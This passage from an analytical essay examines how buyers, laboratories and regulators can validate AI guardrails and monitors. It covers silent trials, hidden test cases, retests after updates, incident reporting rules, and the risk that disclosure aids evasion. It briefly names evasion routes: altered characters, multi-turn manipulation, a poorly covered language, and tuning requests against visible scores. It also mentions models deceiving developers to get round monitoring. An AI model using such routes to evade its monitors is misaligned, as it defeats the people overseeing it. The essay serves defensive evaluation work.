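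Vendors could game this option by giving known testers' accounts a stricter setting than ordinary customers get. Rivals could also abuse it by publishing comparisons with test cases and thresholds chosen to favour their own products. Requiring anyone who publishes results to publish a disclosure sheet as well would make both problems easier to spot.

### Local validation with a silent trial

Suppose a bank runs the hypothetical guardrail on 100,000 of its own prompts without letting it block any. If the vendor's figures hold, the guardrail will flag about 109 prompts, nine of them correctly, and one person could read them all in two hours. If it flags 2,000, the bank will know before it blocks any customer that the vendor's false-positive rate does not apply to its traffic.

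The trial would reveal little about sensitivity, because only about ten of the 100,000 prompts would be harmful. The bank could plant 138 harmful prompts, but these would cover only the tricks its staff had thought of. The bank would also have to keep its existing protections on, because a guardrail running silently does not block any prompts.

The buyer pays for all this, which is hardest for small firms with little traffic and no data scientists. Privacy rules may also prevent staff from reading customers' messages, in which case someone else has to check the alarms.

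If the vendor uses the trial's data to pick the best threshold and then reports accuracy on the same data, the result will look better than later performance, even if no one meant to mislead. The bank can avoid this by setting the threshold on the first half of the data and measuring accuracy on the second. It should also decide before the trial how many false alarms it would accept, because the people running the trial may already have recommended the purchase.

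### Independent tests on hidden cases

An outside laboratory can stop vendors from training on its test cases by keeping them secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI monitors than for eye-screening software. The London researchers could run the products on stored photographs, but many guardrails run on the vendor's own servers, so the vendor receives every test case on first use. A company that kept those prompts could label them and train on them before the next round of testing.

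The EU code addresses this for the models it covers by forbidding companies to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. A laboratory testing a hosted guardrail could ask for the same promise but would struggle to verify that the vendor had kept it. It is safer to send the test cases through ordinary customers' accounts, mixed with real traffic, and to retire them after one use, though replacing them each time is expensive.

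Companies already sell testing, and each has its own interests. In March 2026 the security-testing firm NSS Labs published a framework for guardrail tests that calls for independent and adversarial validation. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the work. AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails that the framework would be used to test. Their engineers probably made it more practical, but they also could have steered it towards what their products do well. Buyers should ask who pays for each round of testing and whether a vendor can withdraw after seeing its score.

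Mindgard, a company that grew out of research at Lancaster University, sells a product that attacks a customer's guardrails with methods such as altered characters, disguised context and manipulation over several messages (Salivio, 2026, *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails*). Mindgard argues that the benchmark scores vendors report can create a false sense of safety, and that guardrails need frequent retesting. The evidence on thresholds and updates supports both claims. But Mindgard benefits when guardrails look weak, because it sells repeated tests. Its customers would also still need a false-positive rate from their own traffic.

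A hidden test would miss local differences, as would the shared laboratories proposed for hospitals. The laboratory running it also has to choose a policy, and a guardrail that follows a different policy will score badly for reasons that may not matter to a particular buyer. Publishing separate results for each kind of harm would reduce this problem.

### Incident reports and retests after updates

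Incident reports can catch problems caused by a change in patients or users, such as the one at the start of the pandemic, while retests catch changes in the software. AI monitors need both, because their users change and vendors keep updating the software.

A retest takes little work because the customer or vendor can run the same texts again automatically. Its power to detect a change depends on the monitor's false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a monitor flags about 30 of 3,000 harmless texts, so a jump to 60 is clearly a real change. At 0.1%, it flags about three, and a rise to six could easily be chance, so the tester needs about ten times as many texts to detect a doubling as reliably. The set must also include harmful texts, because an update can reduce both false alarms and detection, as in Shire and Kim's Mistral test.

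Under the EU code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument must repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. These requirements could reveal a threshold that no longer fits the model, provided the company tests the monitor at the setting it actually uses.

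Incident reports under the code must include a root cause analysis that covers any failure of the safeguards. That would give regulators direct evidence about monitors, though only after serious harm. In California, a developer's report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If nobody is hurt, California's law counts a monitoring failure as an incident only when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Forgetting to switch on a monitor would not qualify by itself. Anthropic's bioweapon guardrails did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, and the law would have required a report of that failure only if serious harm had followed.

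Companies control most of the information in these reporting systems. They can describe an update as minor or decide that an incident falls just short of the legal definition, and they cannot report incidents their monitors never detected. Fewer reports could mean that monitors have improved or that they detect less. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual totals, so buyers will not learn which company's monitor failed.

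### Whether disclosure helps people evade a monitor

Publishing an AI monitor's error rates can help attackers evade it, a risk that doesn't arise with a sepsis model. For example, an attacker who reads that a guardrail misses most harmful requests in Polish can write requests in Polish. Legislators have accepted this argument. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and New York has the same provision (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). In both states the developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

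The objection is much stronger for some facts than for others. Publishing an overall sensitivity of 90% barely helps an attacker, because anyone with an account can already find weaknesses in a public guardrail by trying different wordings. Sensitivity for each language or type of attack would help an attacker more, but it is also what a careful buyer most wants to see. The test prompts are the most dangerous to release, because they include examples the monitor missed. Customers need continuous scores to choose a threshold, but a user who can see them can adjust a request until its score drops. The vendor can prevent this by sending scores to the customer's logs and showing the user only the verdict.

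Secrecy is easier to defend for monitors inside AI companies, because outsiders cannot probe them. AI models also learn from public text, so if a company published a detailed list of what its monitor misses, the monitored models could learn from it. But the company could still publish the share of planted cases the monitor caught without revealing much about how to evade it.

Delaying publication gives a vendor time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. The EU code's limit is 30 business days, though a company can ask for longer if release would materially increase the risk. In the meantime, attackers may find the weakness on their own while customers unknowingly keep relying on the flawed guardrail. A vendor should therefore warn its customers privately at the start of the delay.

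Confidential access lets a regulator or an evaluator see evidence that the public never will. The EU's AI Office receives companies' reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Someone outside the company can then check its argument, but everyone else has to trust that person's judgement, as readers of METR's redacted work on Anthropic do.

For most guardrails, publishing the results without the test items is the better compromise. Readers then get the error rates but cannot check the labels behind them, so the tester should also release a random sample of retired items. The EU code has companies send the AI Office at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, but five is too few for checking labels. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, there would still be a 33% chance that all five examples were labeled correctly (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 30 examples,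 that chance would fall to about 0.1%.
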